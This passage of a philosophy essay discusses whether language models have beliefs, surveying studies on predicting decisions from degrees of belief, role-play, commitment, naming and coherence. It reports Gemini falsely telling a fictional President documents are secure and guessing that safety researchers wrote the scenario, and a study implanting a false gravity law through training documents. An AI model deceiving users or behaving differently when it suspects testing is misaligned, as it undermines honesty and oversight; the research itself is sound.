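On Dennett's account, we should ask how well we can predict a model's behavior by treating it as having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder measured this by testing whether a single number, standing for a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case.

They used 500 cases from each of three subjects:

| Subject | What the model doesn't know | A decision it has to make |
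|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whether a patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
| Werewolf, a game in which players have secret roles | Whether a certain player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | Which of two versions of an experiment gives the higher average result | Which version to follow up first |

Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a range. One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve asked for decisions with stated stakes, in three equivalent forms. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 per cent, told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. If the chance of disease is p,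 the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is above zero when p is above 20 per cent. A consistent decision-maker should therefore change its decision at 20 per cent in all three forms.

Smolin and Wilder call the degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. Nobody observes z directly. They assume that when a model states a probability, its answers scatter around z, and that for each yes-or-no decision the chance P of a "yes" follows the rule

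log [P / (1 − P)] = α + β log [z / (1 − z)], with β above zero.

The values of α and β depend on the question, not on the patient, and together they fix the degree of belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If that point is 0.2 for some bet and β is 2, a model with a degree of belief of 0.3 would accept the bet about 75 per cent of the time, and one with 0.1 about 16 per cent of the time. With a larger β, the probability of accepting would rise more steeply around 0.2.

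The restriction on β matters because a single number could encode any behaviour if we allowed arbitrary rules for decoding it, much as we can find beliefs for a lectern that predict it will stay where it is. With the restriction, a higher degree of belief that the patient is ill can only make screening more likely.

They tested nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. For each model and subject, they used most of the cases to estimate α, β and the other fixed values, and kept a fifth for the test. In each test case, they worked out z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they worked out z from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

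For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions for the weakest models were much worse. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing a more flexible rule, hardly improved the predictions.

The method also worked on unfamiliar questions. Smolin and Wilder estimated a common rule from two of the three forms of decision, or from two of the three subjects, and used it to predict the third. With the most capable models, the rule ranked the answers almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

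Weaker models were more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. The strongest models showed little of this effect. The weaker models may still have had beliefs, since their answers rose and fell with the same hidden number.

How well a model's answers could be predicted also depended on which conversation the evidence came from. In a test with two of the models, answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped predict answers that followed another piece about the same case. But answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were generally better evidence, sometimes much better.

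Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting how highly capable models behave, but not that Dennett is right about what belief is, or that a model needs no particular inner state to have a belief. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, and they warn against assuming that models form or revise beliefs as people do.

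A hospital's risk calculator is a good example for the sceptic. It turns a patient's details into a probability and compares that with a threshold. It would pass the kidney test perfectly, but few people would say it believed that the patient was ill. Dennett could reply, as he does about thermostats, that the calculator's only "beliefs" are about one thing, while the language models gave coherent answers about patients, liars and experiments. That difference is real, but it depends on how many subjects a system can deal with as well as on how predictable it is in each.

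The results also give little support to the view that beliefs are separate stored records. Each question came in its own prompt, which repeated the patient's details and asked the model to reason before answering, so the model didn't need to keep anything about the patient from one question to the next. If it believed that the patient was probably ill, that belief seems more like our belief that zebras don't wear overcoats, which we can produce when asked.

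### Playing along

Smith and colleagues also adopt Dennett's test, but they are less confident about applying it. They picture beliefs, desires and actions as the corners of a triangle, and if we know two, we can often work out the third. When a dog jumps up at the kitchen counter, we assume that it wants food and infer that it thinks there is some there. We are often unsure of both a language model's desires and its beliefs. In an ordinary chat, all its actions are statements, so if it contradicts itself, we can't use other kinds of action to tell which statement it relies on.

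Smolin and Wilder avoid much of this difficulty by telling the model what to aim for. If the prompt specifies how bad each mistake is and the model follows that instruction, only its belief is left to infer. Their most capable models mostly followed the instruction, but the prompts gave models little reason to play a role.

In other tests, it is unclear whether a model takes the prompt seriously. One prompt makes it a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. We could call this answer a lie because it contradicts the events in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have been writing a scene, and an actor who says "The castle is safe" isn't lying to the audience.

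Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger models mostly found them implausible. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that these questions may have suggested the idea to the model, so the answers don't prove that it had regarded the scene as fiction all along. But when the researchers told a model playing one of these parts that it could stop, it nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

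Gemini seems to accept that it is guarding the White House without believing it, as Stalnaker's Bob accepts for the length of a conversation that his baby daughter is a boy. This makes it more important whether we count the network or a single conversation as the believer. If the believer is the network, we can compare what it does in other conversations, as we could watch what Bob later buys for his daughter. If the believer is one conversation, there is no later behaviour outside it to compare, so we can only test whether it drops the claim when the game ends.

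Relying on criteria raises a similar problem. Models fluently assert things, agree with them and give them as reasons, but another explanation for what they say can cancel this evidence, as fear of the police could cancel the evidence of what people said in Moscow in 1937. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write and run programs, since their actions can conflict with what they say. A model that sets an oven to 450°F has at least done more than assert that cakes need that temperature. On Schwitzgebel's account, it might then match much of the stereotype for the belief, although we have no good reason to think it has the feelings of surprise that the stereotype also includes.

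### Who answers for the answer

If believing is a matter of commitment, neither probes nor predictions will settle the question. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom and Wittgenstein to argue that language models produce possible moves in a conversation, while only people keep the score. On his account, an exchange between a person and a model has three features:

1. Only the person who receives an output judges whether it is correct.
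2. Only people are answerable for it.
3. An output has standing in the conversation only if a person takes it up.

Suppose a railway's chatbot tells Ana that the last train leaves at 11.40, and she arrives to find that it has gone. She can complain to the railway, which may owe her a taxi, but the chatbot itself faces no consequences. On Fenoglio's account, it hasn't even made a mistake, because it never made a commitment that it could fail to meet. He thinks the same would be true of a far more capable model, because having commitments means being in a position where others can challenge and penalise you and you bear the consequences. Testing a system's abilities can't establish that it is in that position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

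One reply is to question whether assertion has to work like this. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists four kinds of theory, which define assertions by their governing norms, their effects, their causes or the commitments that accompany them. It proposes asking whether a machine-learning system could satisfy each theory and, if necessary, adapting a notion of assertion that developed around human beings. If assertions are defined by their effects, for instance, it might be enough that Ana relied on the answer. But choosing a definition because models satisfy it would not show that models are answerable in Brandom's sense.

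*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) challenges Fenoglio's third condition more directly. It places truth and meaning in the interaction between a model and those it talks to, "whether human or artificial". It also points out difficulties in interpreting models through Brandom's ideas. One is that his theory deals in separate propositions, while a network's processing is continuous.

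In Smolin and Wilder's study, language models played Werewolf against one another, which makes the challenge more concrete. In one game, a player asks everyone for concrete suspicions with reasons and says it will watch for players who avoid taking a stance. The others have to answer, and the group can vote to exile anyone whose answers don't satisfy it. This looks much like asking for reasons and keeping score. Fenoglio would say that these exchanges have standing only because people set up the game and will eventually read the results. He could add that exile has no consequences for the model once the game is over.

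That is probably the right answer about responsibility, and Ana should certainly send her complaint to the railway. But the game shows that a model can, to some extent, keep track of what others have said and demand reasons for it. The model lacks a standing of its own outside the game, but so does the dog at the biscuit cupboard, so this doesn't settle whether the model lacks beliefs. Fenoglio's argument rules out beliefs in language models only if believing something consists in having such a standing.

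### New names and old norms

A language model might also be like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have said without saying anything itself. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. They reply that a new sentence can get its meaning from words whose meanings people have already settled. But they think new names are a more serious problem for the view.

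Suppose Ana describes three stray cats to a chatbot, and it proposes calling the one with the torn ear "Brindle". It then writes that Brindle is probably the oldest. "Brindle" seems to refer to that cat. Nobody had called the cat that before, so the reference can't come from earlier human use. If the model had beliefs about the cat and intended to name it, that would explain the reference. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this explanation is available to anyone who thinks, like Dennett, that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well. They don't claim that models are conscious.

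The argument is good evidence that the photocopier is the wrong comparison. It is less decisive about belief, because Ana may have given the name its reference herself when she read and accepted the proposal. Fenoglio would presumably say so. A defender of the model's beliefs would need a case in which the name refers to something before any person adopts it, such as when one program names a file and another later fetches it. But in that case it is less obvious that the name refers to the file as a person's name refers to that person, rather than just being a label that makes the second program work.

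Herrmann and Levinstein use coherence to test whether we have found something like belief. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) asks whether coherence is also a norm that models ought to meet, so that there is something wrong with a model that contradicts itself. A thermometer that gives two readings in the same room is faulty but not irrational, whereas someone who believes both that the train has gone and that it hasn't seems to be at fault in a different way.

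Hofweber and his co-authors argue that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. Models might differ in this way because they have different purposes. A model that has learned only to continue human writing does its job well if it continues the writing of flat-earthers as faithfully as that of astronomers, but a model that is supposed to give its users true answers fails at that job whenever it contradicts itself. Hofweber and his co-authors also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. If they are right, a model can be subject to coherence norms without having the social standing that Fenoglio describes.

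### The wrong law of gravity

The accounts can treat the same evidence very differently. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that took for granted that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, and such claims also affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet the model could correctly pick out the law when the researchers asked it what was false in a text that stated the law.

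| Account | Evidence it would accept | Does the model believe the inverse cube law? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner representation | An internal state that meets standards like Herrmann and Levinstein's and plays the role of belief | Doubtful. Probes mostly distinguished such blatant falsehoods from what models had learned normally. |
| Criteria | Asserting the law, agreeing with it and relying on it, with no sign of pretence | In some respects, as with Juliet. |
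| Commitment | Being answerable to others for the law and its consequences | No, on Fenoglio's view. Anyone who publishes its answers is committed to them. |
| What is taken for granted | Leaving open only possibilities in which the law holds, beyond the purposes of one conversation | For some purposes. It seems to have two fragments, as Lewis did about Nassau Street. |
| Prediction | Success in predicting answers to new questions by ascribing the belief | Yes for physics problems, no for requests to find mistakes. |

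The verdicts also depend on what counts as the believer. If the believer is the network, it is in between believing the inverse cube law and not believing it, and we have to say which questions bring out which answer. If the believer is a single conversation, much of the conflict may disappear. A conversation in which the model calculates an orbit could believe the law and another in which it corrects a textbook could reject it, without either contradicting itself.
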